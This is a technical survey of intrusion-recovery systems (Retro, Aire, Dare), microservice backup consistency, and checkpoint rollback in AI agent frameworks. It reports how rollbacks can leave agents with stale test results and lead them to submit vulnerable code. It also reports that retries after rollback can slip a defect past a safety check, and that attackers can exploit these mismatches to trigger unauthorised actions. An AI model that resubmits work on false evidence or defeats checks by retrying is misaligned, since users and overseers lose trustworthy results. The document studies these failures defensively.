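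Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker has not taken over the kernel or changed the logs. Even with a complete log, an attacker can connect two events through a path outside the machine, like the telephone call in Lamport's example. If Eve copies Alice's password and logs in with it a week later, the graph does not link that login to the theft. The administrator would have to identify the login as a second harmful action.

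### Programs that give a different result the second time

Re-running is most useful for programs that do the same thing again unless the repair has changed their input, but many programs don't. When a user logs in remotely, the two computers agree on new random encryption keys, so a recording of the user's side of the exchange is useless in a second run. Retro therefore could not repeat the sessions that took place after the attacker replaced the remote login program. It prompted the administrator to redo each one, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real system. The administrator might instead use Retro's list of affected sessions to decide which files to inspect.

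Any program that draws a random number or reads the clock can cause similar trouble. If Retro has to rerun such a program, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the attack. Retro checks only whether the output differs, so the repair may spread to programs the attack never affected.

Sometimes the repair causes a difference that doesn't matter. The command that created Alice's account assigned her a user number that depended on whether Eve's account existed. With Eve's account gone, the command would have given Alice a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat her entire session. Kim and colleagues avoided this by making Retro first try to create the account with the original number. Other programs that behave similarly would need their own special handling.

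Kim later wrote that the approach works where the system captures all dependencies and can replay actions faithfully. Many servers and workstations fit that description better than web applications do, because much of a web application's activity takes place in users' browsers. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, presents Warp, which adapts the method to web applications and also records what happens in the browser. Warp can rerun past requests with a security patch applied and repair whatever comes out differently, so the administrator doesn't have to find the attack first. Aire, a further successor, extends repair to requests between servers.

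A more recent system, *Ancora* (2025), restores a web application's whole database from a clean snapshot and repeats the recorded operations in order, except the malicious ones. Repeating a recorded operation is simpler than rerunning the program that produced it, but it would not correct a legitimate update whose value came from the attacker's data. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies selective replay to language-model agents.

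Retro remained a prototype. Kim thought people didn't adopt it because it changed a machine's state too aggressively during a repair. For everyday use, it would also have to be able to undo a mistaken repair and let people keep working during a repair. Kim proposed building the repaired files separately and replacing the current ones only after the user accepted the result.

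## Aire: repair across web services with different owners

On 26 January 2011, administrators at SourceForge, which hosted more than 300,000 open-source projects, discovered that an attacker had broken into several of its servers. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe the manual recovery in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. The administrators locked down the affected servers and searched their logs. Two days later they reset the passwords of two million accounts, because they had found signs of attempted password theft and couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. They compared the projects' files with the last backup before the attack, then reinstalled the servers. The recovery took the whole team five days, during which several services were unavailable.

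According to SourceForge, the attacker altered the program that handles remote logins to capture passwords. The company had no evidence that anyone had tampered with project files, but it checked them all and planned to refer anything suspicious to the project's team. SourceForge owned the machines, but a project's developers were better placed to judge whether a change to their code was legitimate.

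Kim and colleagues built Dare to automate such recoveries. Retro undoes a harmful action and reruns whatever that action influenced, and Dare extends this method to several machines. Each network connection carries a random token, which both machines record to link their dependency graphs. If a repair changes the data one machine sends, that machine requests that the other roll back to the start of the connection, and they repeat the exchange. If the data is unchanged, the first machine reuses the recorded replies without involving the other.

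In a test with two machines and a simplified version of the SourceForge attack, the repair took 3.7 seconds when Dare had to rerun the login server from its start, and 0.44 seconds when the server had marked points between logins where Dare could safely start. But Dare assumes that one organisation runs all the machines. The machines accept one another's repair requests because they share a secret key, and both ends of a connection must take part in the repair at the same time.

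### When somebody else owns the service

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) uses the example of a small firm with three web services, one for customer records, one for staff records and one that manages permissions for the other two. An attacker who exploits a bug in the permissions service could access and change the staff records.

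Each service has a record of the requests it sent and received, but not of what the other services did with them, so nobody has the whole dependency graph. The company that runs the permissions service has no authority to roll back another company's database. Some services may be offline, and an attacker could involve their own server and keep it offline to delay any recovery that waits for every participant. Chandra and colleagues say the usual alternative is manual recovery, in which one administrator emails another.

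Kim and colleagues had already listed what Dare would need to work between organisations that don't trust one another. Its tokens would have to be impossible to forge, and each organisation would need a policy on which repairs to accept. One machine might send the other a complete correction to a past message, instead of the two repeating the exchange together. Chandra and colleagues built Aire, which works by sending such corrections.

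### Four kinds of correction

Every participating service runs Aire on its own servers. Aire logs the service's requests, responses and database accesses, and keeps old versions of its database records. It also gives each request and response an identifier, which the service at the other end stores.

An administrator starts a repair by selecting the harmful request, and Aire undoes the request on the service that received it, much as Retro would. If this changes anything that service exchanged with another, Aire queues a correction for the other service.

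| Correction | When Aire sends it |
|---|---|
| replace | The service should have sent a different request |
| delete | The service should not have sent the request |
| create | The service should have sent a request but did not |
| replace_response | The service gave the wrong answer to a request |

The receiving service repairs itself in the same way and may then send corrections of its own. Neither service needs access to the other's database or has to wait for the other. If a rerun program sends a new or changed request, Aire immediately gives the program a "timeout" response, which web applications already have to handle. When the real response arrives, Aire repairs the program's work again.

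A *create* correction must specify when the new request should have happened, but the services have no common clock. So the sender names two earlier messages it exchanged with the receiver, and the receiver runs the request at a point between them. This method can't specify the request's order relative to messages with a third service. Vector time, which Matthews used for shared files, could do so, but Chandra and colleagues thought it might add high overhead and had not yet found a need for it.

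Aire's designers argue informally that the corrections eventually repair every affected service. Suppose all the services' histories are correct up to time *t*ᵢ, and the next message that the attack affected arrived at *t*ᵢ₊₁. Everything the sender had received before it sent that message is now correct, so rerunning the sender produces the correct message. Once the receiver has processed the correction, all histories are correct up to *t*ᵢ₊₁. Repeating this step corrects every service's history up to the present.

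The argument assumes that every correction is delivered and that a program given the same inputs produces the same outputs. Aire therefore also records inputs such as clock readings. The argument covers only messages between services that run Aire. If a person reads a number on one site and types it into another, Aire has no message to correct.

### A false login and a piece of code

Chandra and colleagues tested Aire with three existing applications: Askbot, a question-and-answer forum; Dpaste, a site for sharing pieces of code; and a login service that uses OAuth, a protocol that lets people use an account on one site to sign in to another. The team modelled the attack on a vulnerability that a researcher had recently found in Facebook.

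| Request | Original run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrator to OAuth service | Turns on a test setting that approves every email address | The administrator cancels this request |
| 2. Attacker to OAuth service | Starts signing up to Askbot as another user | No correction |
| 3. Attacker to Askbot | Registers with the victim's email address | Askbot reruns the request, which fails |
| 4. Askbot to OAuth service | Asks whether the address is genuine and receives a yes | The OAuth service sends Askbot an error as the corrected response |
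| 5. Attacker to Askbot | Posts a question that contains code | Askbot reruns the request, which fails |
| 6. Askbot to Dpaste | Publishes the code | Askbot tells Dpaste to delete the request |

The OAuth service sent one correction, to Askbot, and needed no information about Dpaste. Askbot then sent a correction to Dpaste, which removed the code and notified a user who had already downloaded it. Askbot had also emailed its users a daily summary that included the attacker's question. Aire could not recall the email, so it sent the administrator a corrected version.

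In a test with 100 legitimate users, who each posted five questions and viewed the list of questions, Aire reran 105 of Askbot's 2,196 requests. Most of the rerun requests were views of the list, because the attacker had posted a question early and it appeared on everyone's page. Aire computed the corrected pages but had no way to send them to the users' browsers.

Askbot's repair took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original activity, although each rerun request took about ten times as long as before. The prototype stops serving users while it repairs a service, so a repair that affects weeks of work on a busy site could cause a long interruption.

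When the researchers repeated the attack with Dpaste offline, the other two services repaired themselves immediately, which closed the vulnerability. Dpaste deleted the code once it was back online. In another run, Dpaste never came back online, and Aire notified Askbot's administrator that the correction had not reached it.

Aire also recovered from three attacks on linked spreadsheets that the researchers had written. One spreadsheet held a list of permitted users and copied it to two others.

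- The administrator mistakenly added the attacker to the list, and the attacker changed cells in both of the other spreadsheets.
- The administrator let anyone edit the list, and the attacker added themselves before making similar changes.
- The attacker changed a cell in one spreadsheet, and a script copied the change to another.

Cancelling the administrator's mistake removed the attacker's changes and kept everyone else's. Aire had to rerun all the requests the two spreadsheets had received since the mistake, because every request checked the list.

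### One service corrected, another not

While Dpaste was offline, the attacker's post was gone from Askbot but the code was still on Dpaste. Chandra and colleagues call this a *partially repaired state*. Each service reopens as soon as it has repaired itself, so users and other services can see such states.

Suppose a storage service holds the value *a*. An attacker replaces it with *b*, and a client reads *b*. The service then cancels the attacker's write. The client reads again and gets *a* before the correction to its first read arrives. The client would have seen the same two values if somebody else had written *a* between its reads.

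Chandra and colleagues therefore give developers a rule that a repair should look like ordinary requests that another client is making now. An application that already handles other clients' changes then needs no special code for partially repaired states.

The rule fails for a lock service. If a repair gives a lock to a different program from the one that originally received it, both programs may act as its holder until the corrections arrive. An ordinary request could not have caused this, because the service exists to prevent two programs from holding the same lock at once.

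A service that keeps a permanent history of versions also needs changes to work with Aire. If repair removes version *b*, a client that earlier saw *a* and *b* in the list of versions will now see only *a*, which no ordinary request could cause. Adding another copy of *a* at the end would preserve the history, but Aire also has to correct the client's earlier list, and the corrected list would contradict the history the service now shows.

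Aire solves this by letting the history branch, as the version-control program Git does. Suppose the versions are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the attacker wrote *b*. Aire starts a new branch after *a*, adds *c* and *d* to it again, and makes it the current branch, while keeping the old one available. The new copies of *c* and *d* have new identifiers, which avoids the factory database's problem of reused version numbers.

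Chandra and colleagues studied ten popular web services, including Amazon S3, Dropbox, GitHub and Facebook. All ten offered simple reads and writes in which the last write wins, and five also offered version histories. They concluded that partial repair would work with most of the services if some of the version histories were changed. Many of the services do not publish their code, so the study relied on descriptions of their interfaces (Chandra, 2013, *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications*). The study therefore doesn't show how applications that use these services would behave during a repair.

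The rule also does not correct decisions that a client has already made. If the price file in the earlier example were a web service, a repair might change the price from 120 to 100. Q would see an ordinary price change and could keep its order at 120. The order would remain an orphan until Q received the correction and reran its work. Meanwhile, an attacker can continue to use any unrepaired service they can still reach.

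### Who may change the past

Repair requests are a security risk. If anyone with an old request's identifier could change that request, an attacker who broke into one service could use the identifiers stored there to rewrite records on many other services.

Aire therefore applies a correction only if the receiving application approves it. The application can compare the original message with the new one and look up the state of its database at the time of the original. In the default policy Chandra describes, a correction to a request must come with valid credentials for the user who made the original request. The policy rejects *create* corrections because they have no original request to check.

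Chandra argues that this policy gives an attacker no extra power, since anyone with a user's credentials could do the same damage directly. Whether this is true depends on the service. The sender of an email normally can't remove it from the recipient's mailbox, but a *delete* correction might. Chandra and colleagues use a similar example to explain why each application has to set its own policy.

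Strict checks can also block legitimate repairs. In one of the spreadsheet tests, the credentials for the second spreadsheet had expired, so that spreadsheet rejected the corrections. Aire kept the corrections until the user who had created the copying script logged in again and renewed the credentials.

### Overhead and porting

Aire reduced the number of requests Askbot could handle by 19% when users were reading and by 30% when they were posting.

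| Workload | Without Aire | With Aire | Storage per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the list of questions | 21.58 requests per second | 17.58 | 5.52 KB |
| Posting questions | 23.26 requests per second | 16.20 | 9.24 KB |

At full load this adds about 8 GB of logs a day for reading and 12 GB for posting. By Chandra and colleagues' own figures, a three-terabyte disk would hold a year of logs for reading but only about eight months for posting, though they write that it should hold a year of logs at the worst-case rate.

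Porting applications to Aire took little code. The researchers added 55 lines to Askbot, Dpaste and the OAuth service, which total 183,000 lines, to decide which corrections to accept. The spreadsheet needed 26 lines to handle rejected corrections and 44 to add branches to its version history. These figures exclude about 3,000 lines of changes to Django, the framework all the applications ran on, and 2,800 lines for the program that controls repairs. Services built on other frameworks would need their own equivalent.

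A larger obstacle is that every affected service has to run Aire. If one doesn't, Aire can notify an administrator, but it can't track the attack's effects beyond that service.

Chandra and colleagues knew of no significant real attack that had spread through linked web services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from the Drift application to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and access email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft, which runs Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke one set of tokens, and Google revoked another. Drift's customers then had to check their own connected systems.

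Aire could not have undone this attack, because it reverses changes to data, and these attackers mainly copied data. They also searched the copies for passwords and access keys. Aire, like Retro, can't link a later login to the theft of these credentials.

Later systems address less of the problem than Aire does. For outside services, *Ancora* only identifies the attacker's requests and generates notifications. *µVerum*, by Matos, Pardal and colleagues, handles many services, but only within a single application with a central administrator. It reverses a harmful request by running a compensating operation in each service that the request reached.

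µVerum keeps the application running during a repair and lets developers restrict some operations in the meantime. If an attacker has changed a price in an online shop, for example, the shop can block purchases of that item until the price is correct. However, µVerum's dependency graph contains only the operations that the harmful request triggered. A customer who bought the item at the wrong price before the repair made a separate request, so the graph does not include that purchase.

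### The BAC theorem

Many services keep backups but no log detailed enough for a system like Aire. Restoring one service from a backup can then leave it inconsistent with the others, even if there was no attack. This risk is common with *microservices* (such as those libDSE connects), which are small services that each have their own database and often their own team.

In *Consistent Disaster Recovery for Microservices* (2018), Pardon, Pautasso and Zimmermann call the underlying trade-off the BAC theorem, for backup, availability and consistency. According to the theorem, "it is not possible to have both availability and consistency" while backing up a whole microservice application. Availability here means that clients can both read and update every service during the backup, and consistency means that every reference from one service to another leads to something that exists.

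Suppose one service stores customers and another stores orders.

| Time | Customer service | Order service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes a backup | |
| 2 | adds customer 3 | |
| 3 | | adds order 3, which refers to customer 3 |
| 4 | | makes a backup |
| 5 | loses its database and restores the backup from time 1 | |

Order 3 now refers to a customer who does not exist. Restoring the order service as well would not help, because its backup also contains order 3. The two backups record an effect without its cause, like the inconsistent checkpoints in the price file example.

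If the order service had made its backup at time 1 and the customer service at time 4, restoring both backups would leave customer 3 without an order. Pardon and colleagues call customer 3 "orphan state" because nothing refers to it, but it is not an orphan in the rollback sense, since nothing it depends on is missing. Chandy and Lamport's test would accept this state and treat the order as a message still in transit. But the order may never arrive, because the client that placed it finished long ago.

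The informal proof compares two ways to make the backups. If each service makes its own backup while clients keep updating the application, an update that affects two services may appear in only one of the backups. If all the services instead stop accepting updates until the slowest one has finished its backup, the backups agree, but clients can't make changes in the meantime.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

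- Each service has its own database, and each piece of data belongs to one service.
- Other services hold references to that data, and no shared database checks that the references are valid.
- Some operations change the state of more than one service.
- Services either make their backups independently or stop updates to coordinate them.

The last assumption is the easiest to challenge, because Chandy and Lamport's algorithm can record a consistent state without stopping the computation. Pardon and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the algorithm relies on messages arriving reliably and in order, which only partly matches how microservices communicate. Every team would also have to build its service to follow the algorithm, so the services would no longer be independent.

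The theorem is therefore better understood as a limit on services that operate independently than as proof that a consistent backup always requires stopping updates. The abstract for a 2019 talk by Pautasso (HPI, 2019) is closer to this reading because it replaces availability with "full autonomy during normal operations".

Pardon and colleagues also mention rolling every service back to the time of the oldest backup. In the example, the order service would return to time 1 and lose order 3. This makes the services consistent but discards more work, which many businesses would not accept.

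Otherwise, the developers have to decide how to handle each broken reference. Someone could enter customer 3 again, or the order service could keep its own copy of the customer details it needs. If the customer service missed only recent events, it could request them again from another service that still has them. A lost airline reservation is harder to repair, because the booking system may sell the seat to somebody else before the first passenger complains. Where such errors would be too damaging, Pardon and colleagues recommend putting the related data in one database and backing it up together, even though the services then lose some of their independence.

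## Five agent frameworks and the state their checkpoints leave out

Order 3 lost its customer because the two services made their backups at different times. A single AI agent can have the same problem because its work is spread across a conversation, files, running programs and outside services, and few checkpoints cover all of them.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web service. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the *framework*, runs the tools. The framework sends the model the conversation so far, runs any tool call in the model's output, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. The agent's memory therefore consists of the conversation and whatever files or databases it can read. It usually works in one directory, its *workspace*. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls, so users want a way to return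 to an earlier state when the agent breaks something or a crash interrupts the task.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that offer rollback recovery, sorts them by recovery boundary, meaning what each one restores, and then tests five. LangGraph and CrewAI restore the framework's own records, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. Hermes and Cline restore the files in the workspace. E2B restores a whole *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs.

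### What a rollback restores

| Framework | When it saves | What a rollback can restore | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After every step of the workflow | Messages, intermediate results, the next steps | Files, running programs, long-term stores |
| CrewAI | After each finished task, by default | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | Files, running programs |
| Hermes | Before it changes files, if the user has turned checkpoints on | Project files, the last turn of the conversation | Earlier turns, running programs, large files |
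| Cline | After each tool use | Project files, the conversation, or both | Running programs, files outside the project |
| E2B | When the application asks | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

None of the five restores outside services.

A LangGraph workflow is a graph whose nodes call the model or a tool. LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called super-steps and saves the graph's state after each round. After a rollback, it skips the nodes that finished before the checkpoint and runs the later ones again. *Checkpointers*, part of the documentation from LangGraph's developer, LangChain, warns that the later nodes repeat their model calls and their requests to other services. Developers can instead save only when the run ends, which is faster, but a crash then loses everything since the start.

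*DeltaBox* (2026) points out that LangGraph's checkpoints cannot undo what an agent's commands did to the machine. The checkpoints also omit some of the agent's memory. Applications can keep user preferences and other lasting facts in "stores", which LangChain describes as outside the graph state. If an agent saves a mistaken preference in a store and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the preference remains. The agent may then read it in its second run, which makes the store a hidden channel from the rolled-back work to the work that replaces it.

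CrewAI divides a job into tasks for several agents. After a rollback, it skips every task that the checkpoint lists as finished and reuses the saved output, even if the task also wrote a file that has since disappeared. According to CrewAI, if an automatic save fails, the framework logs the failure and continues, so the latest checkpoint may be older than the user expects.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, keeps its checkpoints in a separate Git repository. *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes takes a checkpoint before it edits a file or runs a destructive command, but at most once per directory in each conversation turn. It skips files larger than 10 megabytes and projects with more than 50,000 files. It takes no checkpoints when its commands run in a container.

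By default, a Hermes rollback leaves a file alone if the user has edited it since Hermes last wrote it. Hermes detects such edits by comparing the file with a fingerprint of what its own file tools last wrote. A change that Hermes made through a terminal command would therefore also look like a user's edit, so the rollback would leave it in place. Keeping the user's work is sensible, but the restored project can combine files from different times, such as an old program with a new configuration file.

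Cline, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's editor, copies all the project files after every tool use and links each copy to a position in the conversation. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

With E2B, the application decides when to take a snapshot and rolls back by starting a new sandbox from it. According to E2B, the original sandbox keeps running after the snapshot, so it could keep acting alongside the restored one unless the application stops it. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter option that leaves out memory, so the sandbox has to reboot and the application has to restart its services.

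### Three moments in one state

Wu and colleagues describe all five designs with one model. It treats each part of the agent system that changes separately as a process, including the conversation, the workspace and any helper agents. This is how AIPC treated files. A checkpoint covers a set *K* of these processes. After a rollback at time *t*ᵣ, the agent resumes from

*X* = (*s*ᵢ for every *i* in *K*, *ρ*ⱼ for every *j* not in *K*, *W* at time *t*ᵣ)

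Here *s*ᵢ is the saved state of process *i*, *ρ*ⱼ is whatever state the uncovered process *j* has, and *W* is the outside world. An uncovered process may still be running with newer state than the checkpoint, or it may have restarted with older state. The resumed agent can therefore combine states that may never have existed together, such as a conversation from noon, a workspace rebuilt from the morning's template and a mailbox as it is in the evening.

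Some processes are easy to overlook when choosing *K*. For example, the server that runs the language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, to reuse them later. Deleting messages from a conversation therefore does not always remove their effect on the model's output. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when such results survived an abandoned line of work, they changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the new request no longer contained the abandoned text.

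### Tests that passed on another file

In the clearest example from Wu and colleagues' paper, a coding agent fixes a security flaw and tests the result. Suppose the user then restores only the files.

| Step | File | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The framework takes a checkpoint | vulnerable | no test result |
| 2. The agent patches the file | patched | records the patch |
| 3. The agent runs the tests | patched | records that the tests passed |
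| 4. The user restores the files | vulnerable | still records that the tests passed |

The agent may submit the vulnerable file, because its conversation lists the patch and the tests as done. Each half of the restored state is genuine, but the test result is an orphan because it depends on the erased patch.

Chandy and Lamport's counting test detects this if the workspace counts as a process, because the conversation has received a test result that the restored workspace never sent. Chandy and Lamport record messages in transit separately, but Wu and colleagues do not. Their model counts any pending work that a framework saves as part of a process's state.

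Restoring only the conversation causes the opposite problem. The file stays patched, but the agent has no record of changing it and might add the same lines again. Restoring the file and the conversation together avoids both mismatches.

Hermes can produce the first mismatch without offering the choice, because a rollback removes only the latest turn of the conversation. That is enough if the agent patched and tested the file in that turn. But if the user has since asked for two more changes, rolling back to the checkpoint before the patch removes only the last of those requests, and the conversation still contains the patch and the test result.

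Keeping the conversation after a rollback is useful because it shows the agent what it has already tried. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was productive but the code broke. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a stricter design, in which Google's coding agent restores files and conversation together, then offers the interrupted tool call again. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores both, but gives the agent separate notes on its earlier attempts so that it can learn from a failed patch without treating old test results as current.

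An agent could also discover the mismatch by reopening the file, but it would be unwise to rely on this. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those, the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and continued unchanged. These runs did not involve rollbacks, but a restored agent would also need to check for such evidence and act on it.

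### Five kinds of failure

Wu and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a correctly restored checkpoint can mislead an agent.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint omits internal state that the agent needs | The framework records a deployment file as valid, but a crash replaces that file with an unchecked template |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored parts come from different points in the run | The conversation says the tests passed, but the file predates the patch |
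| Changed external state | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent restores a list of recipients that includes somebody who has left the company |
| Divergent replay | Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second |
| Unrecorded external effect | The rollback erases the record of something the agent did outside | The agent requests a second access key and loses track of the first, which still works |

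For changed external state, they define a test Γ(*s*, *W*), which equals 1 if the assumptions in the agent's state *s* hold in the outside world *W*, and 0 otherwise. The failure occurs when Γ was 1 at the checkpoint and is 0 at the rollback. None of the systems they reviewed had a general way to check this before resuming. Often the framework could not check it on its own, because another organisation holds the data.

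Divergent replay also occurs in ordinary programs, such as P with its clock-dependent price, but it is routine in agents because model output is usually generated partly at random. Repeated rollbacks can also make a safety check less reliable by allowing several attempts to pass it. If each random selection of tests has a 20% chance of missing a defect, and every failure is followed by a rollback and retry, the chance of a wrong pass within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

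### 1,735 rollbacks

To find out how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks on all five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-v4 as the language model. Of these, 241 tasks came from TerminalBench and involve work such as programming and system configuration. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involve shell commands, databases and a simulated household.

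Each run first ran to the end. An automated pipeline then reconstructed which events had read or changed which pieces of state, and looked for possible failures. It restored one randomly chosen checkpoint through the framework's own mechanism and compared the result with the original run. If a step might turn out differently when repeated, the pipeline repeated the later work three times.

LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes and Cline took checkpoints when they normally would. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. The table combines the two benchmarks, with 347 runs per framework. A run with several failures counts under each.

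| Framework | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed external state | Divergent replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All | 1,166 | 489 | 198 | 1,174 | 40 |

LangGraph and CrewAI, which do not save workspace files, had incomplete coverage in 90% of their runs. Hermes and Cline save them but still had incomplete coverage in 78%, because their checkpoints omit running programs, installed software and files outside the project. Hermes and Cline also had inconsistent checkpoints in 70% of runs, while LangGraph and CrewAI had none. Including files in a checkpoint makes this failure possible unless the framework also restores the matching conversation. Cline's count depends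 on which restore option the user picks.

E2B had neither failure, because it captures files and running programs at the same instant. But if the agent runs outside the sandbox and only sends commands into it, the application has to save and restore the conversation itself, and the conversation can again disagree with the state of the sandbox.

CrewAI's zero for changed external state may reflect when it takes checkpoints more than how it is designed. Wu and colleagues explain that CrewAI takes its checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on any external state. But by default CrewAI saves when a task finishes, and by then an agent with several tasks could have relied on a lot of external state. Wu and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the frameworks because each saves at different moments.

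### "Now" after a rollback

Wu and colleagues also searched the runs for expressions whose meaning depends on when or where the agent reads them. They found 1,357, including 222 uses of "now", 178 of "current state" and 87 of "this environment".

Suppose an agent decides at 9:00 to delete all backups more than a day old "as of now", and the framework saves that plan. If the agent resumes from the checkpoint at 17:00, the plan covers eight more hours of backups. The agent could have avoided this by including the time in the plan. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exact times, names and versions, much as Cheriton and Skeen attached a version to each price.

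This count covers cases where an error was possible. The phrase "this task" usually means the same thing after a rollback, and only 198 runs had a confirmed failure caused by changed external state.

### What the counts measure

Wu and colleagues present these as security failures, but they define security-relevant state broadly, as any state whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That covers most of the files an agent works on. A case counted as incomplete coverage if the pipeline found that a relevant piece of state differed from its version at the checkpoint, even if the resumed agent did nothing wrong, such as when it simply overwrote a leftover file.

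The 1,166 cases therefore measure how often a rollback leaves a mismatch that could matter, and a much smaller share probably ends in a wrong result. The figure for divergent replay may also overstate the problem, because a second run that solves the task correctly in a different way could count as a failure. However, Wu and colleagues showed in controlled demonstrations on three of the frameworks that an attacker who can influence an agent's task could exploit such mismatches to cause actions the user had not authorised.

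A language model did much of the labelling, including deciding which state was relevant. The researchers then labelled every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were correct, with the lowest rate, 96.6%, for incomplete coverage. This is good evidence that the pipeline applied the definitions consistently, but the definitions are still broad.

The study rolled back finished runs to random checkpoints, whereas users normally roll back after something has gone wrong, often to a point shortly before the mistake. More later work may therefore conflict with the restored state in the study than in real use.

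The count of 40 unrecorded external effects almost certainly understates the risk for agents in everyday use. Most of the tasks involved only local files, databases or simulations, and a separate test by Wu and colleagues of payments, messages and similar actions found failures in most cases. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied had the same limitation, since 92 of the 95 never touched a shared or third-party system. Wu and colleagues also ran each task in its own sandbox, so their results do not cover several agents sharing a workspace.

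Better checkpoints would not fix every failed run. In Wang and colleagues' sample, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough for recovery in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. These labels also came from a language model, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human labels.

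### Forbidding changes outside the sandbox

One way to make rollback complete is to stop agents from changing anything the checkpoint does not cover. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training system scores the attempts and adjusts the model based on the scores. Each attempt runs in a container, a kind of sandbox, and the median attempt in the paper's measurements took nearly eight minutes.

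A container failure can distort training as well as waste time. In one reported example, a container ran out of memory and the error message appeared in the conversation like any other result. The model responded as if the error came from the program it was fixing and changed its approach, so the training system would have learned from a distorted attempt.

Belayer requires a sandbox that prevents writes outside the container. The state it has to save after action *k* is then

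*P*ₖ = (*L*ₖ, *F*ₖ, *R*ₖ)

where *L*ₖ is the conversation, *F*ₖ the files and *R*ₖ the running programs. Once an action has finished, Belayer freezes the container and copies its files and programs. It accepts the checkpoint only when both copies are complete, and links it to the conversation at the same point. After a failure, it restores all three in a new container and lets the model generate its next actions afresh. Those actions may differ from the lost ones, but this does no harm inside the sandbox, because the restored conversation contains no decisions that depend on the lost actions.

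The container is idle while the model writes its next response, so Belayer tries to take checkpoints then. It compares the work a checkpoint might save with the delay it might cause, and takes one if

*p* × *C* ≥ E[max(0, *c* − *R*)]

Here *p* is the chance that the container fails during a step, *C* is the time needed to redo the work since the last checkpoint, *c* is the time the new checkpoint takes, *R* is the time left before the model responds, and E is the expected value. If the chance of failure is 1% and redoing the work would take 300 seconds, Belayer allows an expected delay of up to three seconds.

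To test recovery, Zhou and colleagues scheduled failures at 600 random times during short sequences of file and memory operations, and 593 of the failures interrupted a sequence. Every sequence ended with the same files and memory as one without a failure. Belayer restored a checkpoint in 530 cases and restarted the sequence in the other 63 because no checkpoint was ready yet. The operations were fixed in advance rather than chosen by a language model, so the test shows whether Belayer restores state correctly, but not how a model behaves afterwards.

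In a test with a real model and a 1% chance of failure at each step, the work took 48.7% longer when failed attempts were restarted from the beginning, but only 1.5% longer with Belayer. The overhead depends heavily on the disk.

| Checkpoint policy | Extra time, hard disk | Extra time, solid-state disk |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 276.7% | 12.5% |
| After every third action | 44.4% | 6.3% |
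| Belayer's rule | 21.6% | 2.1% |

The caption on these disk figures still includes the word "REDO", so they may be provisional.

The larger drawback is that an agent under these rules can't send an email, make a payment, update a shared database or write to a directory on the host machine. That is acceptable in training, where nobody needs the effects and the model's actions are not yet trustworthy. But when an agent is doing real work, the purpose of the task is often to make such a change. Blocking writes also doesn't stop the outside world from changing, so an agent that can read web pages or download software may find something different after a rollback.

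*TenonAgent* (2026) instead restricts what an agent leaves running. To free memory, it shuts down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them later from saved files. This is safe only if each action runs as a new process that has completely finished and everything the next action needs is in designated directories. If a task needs a web server in the background, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox in memory.

*Planarian* (2026) lets agents change remote services. It takes a snapshot of the local files and programs and records a compensating action for each remote change. A rollback restores the snapshot and then carries out those actions. Wang and colleagues note that this works only if a suitable compensating action exists and succeeds.

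## Payments and other requests repeated after a rollback

None of the five frameworks restores outside services, so rolling back an agent does not undo a bank transfer it made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference for the transfer, and the bank carries it out. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, but a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again.

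| Step | Agent's memory | Bank's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The framework takes a checkpoint | payment still to make | empty |
| 2. The agent pays with reference A | paid, reference A | $500 (A) |
| 3. The agent crashes and the framework restores it | payment still to make | $500 (A) |
| 4. The agent pays with reference B | paid, reference B | $500 (A), $500 (B) |

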